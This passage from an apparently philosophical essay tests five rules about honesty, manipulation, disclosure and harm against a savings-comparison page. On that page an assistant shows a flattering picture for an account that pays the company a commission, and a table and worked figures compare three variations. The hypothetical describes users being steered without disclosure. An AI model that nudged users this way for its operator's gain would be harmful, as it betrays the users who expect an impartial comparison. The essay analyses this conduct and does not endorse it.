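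The last test is whom the influence serves. A smoking warning is for the smoker's benefit, while the sunny photograph is for the company's. This test is the easiest to apply, because commissions leave records. But it would wrongly rule out the interview suit, which serves the applicant, and wrongly allow a company to secretly steer users towards whatever it thought was best for them. It is therefore more useful for choosing which pages to inspect than which to forbid.

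### The savings page and three variations

Changing one feature of the savings page at a time shows what triggers each rule. In every version, the stated terms are accurate, users have no false beliefs about fees or safety, and account B pays slightly more interest.

In the first variation, the assistant tosses a coin for each user to decide which account gets the sunny picture. In the second, it keeps the original pictures but adds a line beside them disclosing the commission and the reason for the sunny picture. In the third, it shows account A with a photograph of the bank's branch near the user's home, and account B, whose bank has no branches, with a picture of its app. The company still earns its commission on A in all three variations but discloses it only in the second.

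| Rule | Original page | Coin toss | Influence disclosed | Relevant pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims only | Allows the pictures, but perhaps not the silence about the commission | Allows the pictures, and the silence is less misleading | Allows | Allows the pictures, with the same doubt about the commission |
| Wide honesty | Forbids, if someone meant to distort users' judgement | Allows | Probably still forbids, because the picture has the same purpose | Allows, if the pictures give a fair impression |
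| Manipulation | Forbids on most definitions | Probably allows | Allows if manipulation must be hidden; otherwise may forbid | Usually allows |
| Disclosure | Forbids | Allows, though a short note might be wise | Allows | Requires disclosure if the commission affected the choice of pictures |
| Effects or harm | Forbids only if a small loss counts | Depends on whether gains can cancel losses | Depends on whether users choose differently | Allows, if the pictures help users choose well |

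In the coin-toss case, the effects rule's result depends on whether it counts the average loss or individual losses. If the sunny picture sways one in 200 of a million users with $10,000 each, the original page costs 5,000 people about $50 each in the first year. With the coin toss, 2,500 people move to A and lose about $50 each, while 2,500 move to B and gain the same amount. The average loss is zero, but the picture still leaves 2,500 people worse off.

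A rule based on averages would allow this, but one that protects each user might not. Most rules based on purpose would also allow it, because nobody is using the picture to steer anyone.

The rules are more evenly split on whether disclosure is enough. The extra line fixes the problem if the wrong lies in hiding the influence, but if it lies in using a picture that has nothing to do with the choice, the company has only admitted what it is doing. An adviser who announces that he will favour one side is more honest than one who hides it, but he still isn't giving the impartial comparison the client asked for.

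The relevant pictures are the easiest to defend, because a nearby branch is a reason for someone who often deposits cash to choose account A. But a company can choose relevant pictures selectively. If it had a photograph of B's branch but showed the app instead because A pays a commission, the page would leave out something that matters to the user, and even the claims-only rule could cover that omission.
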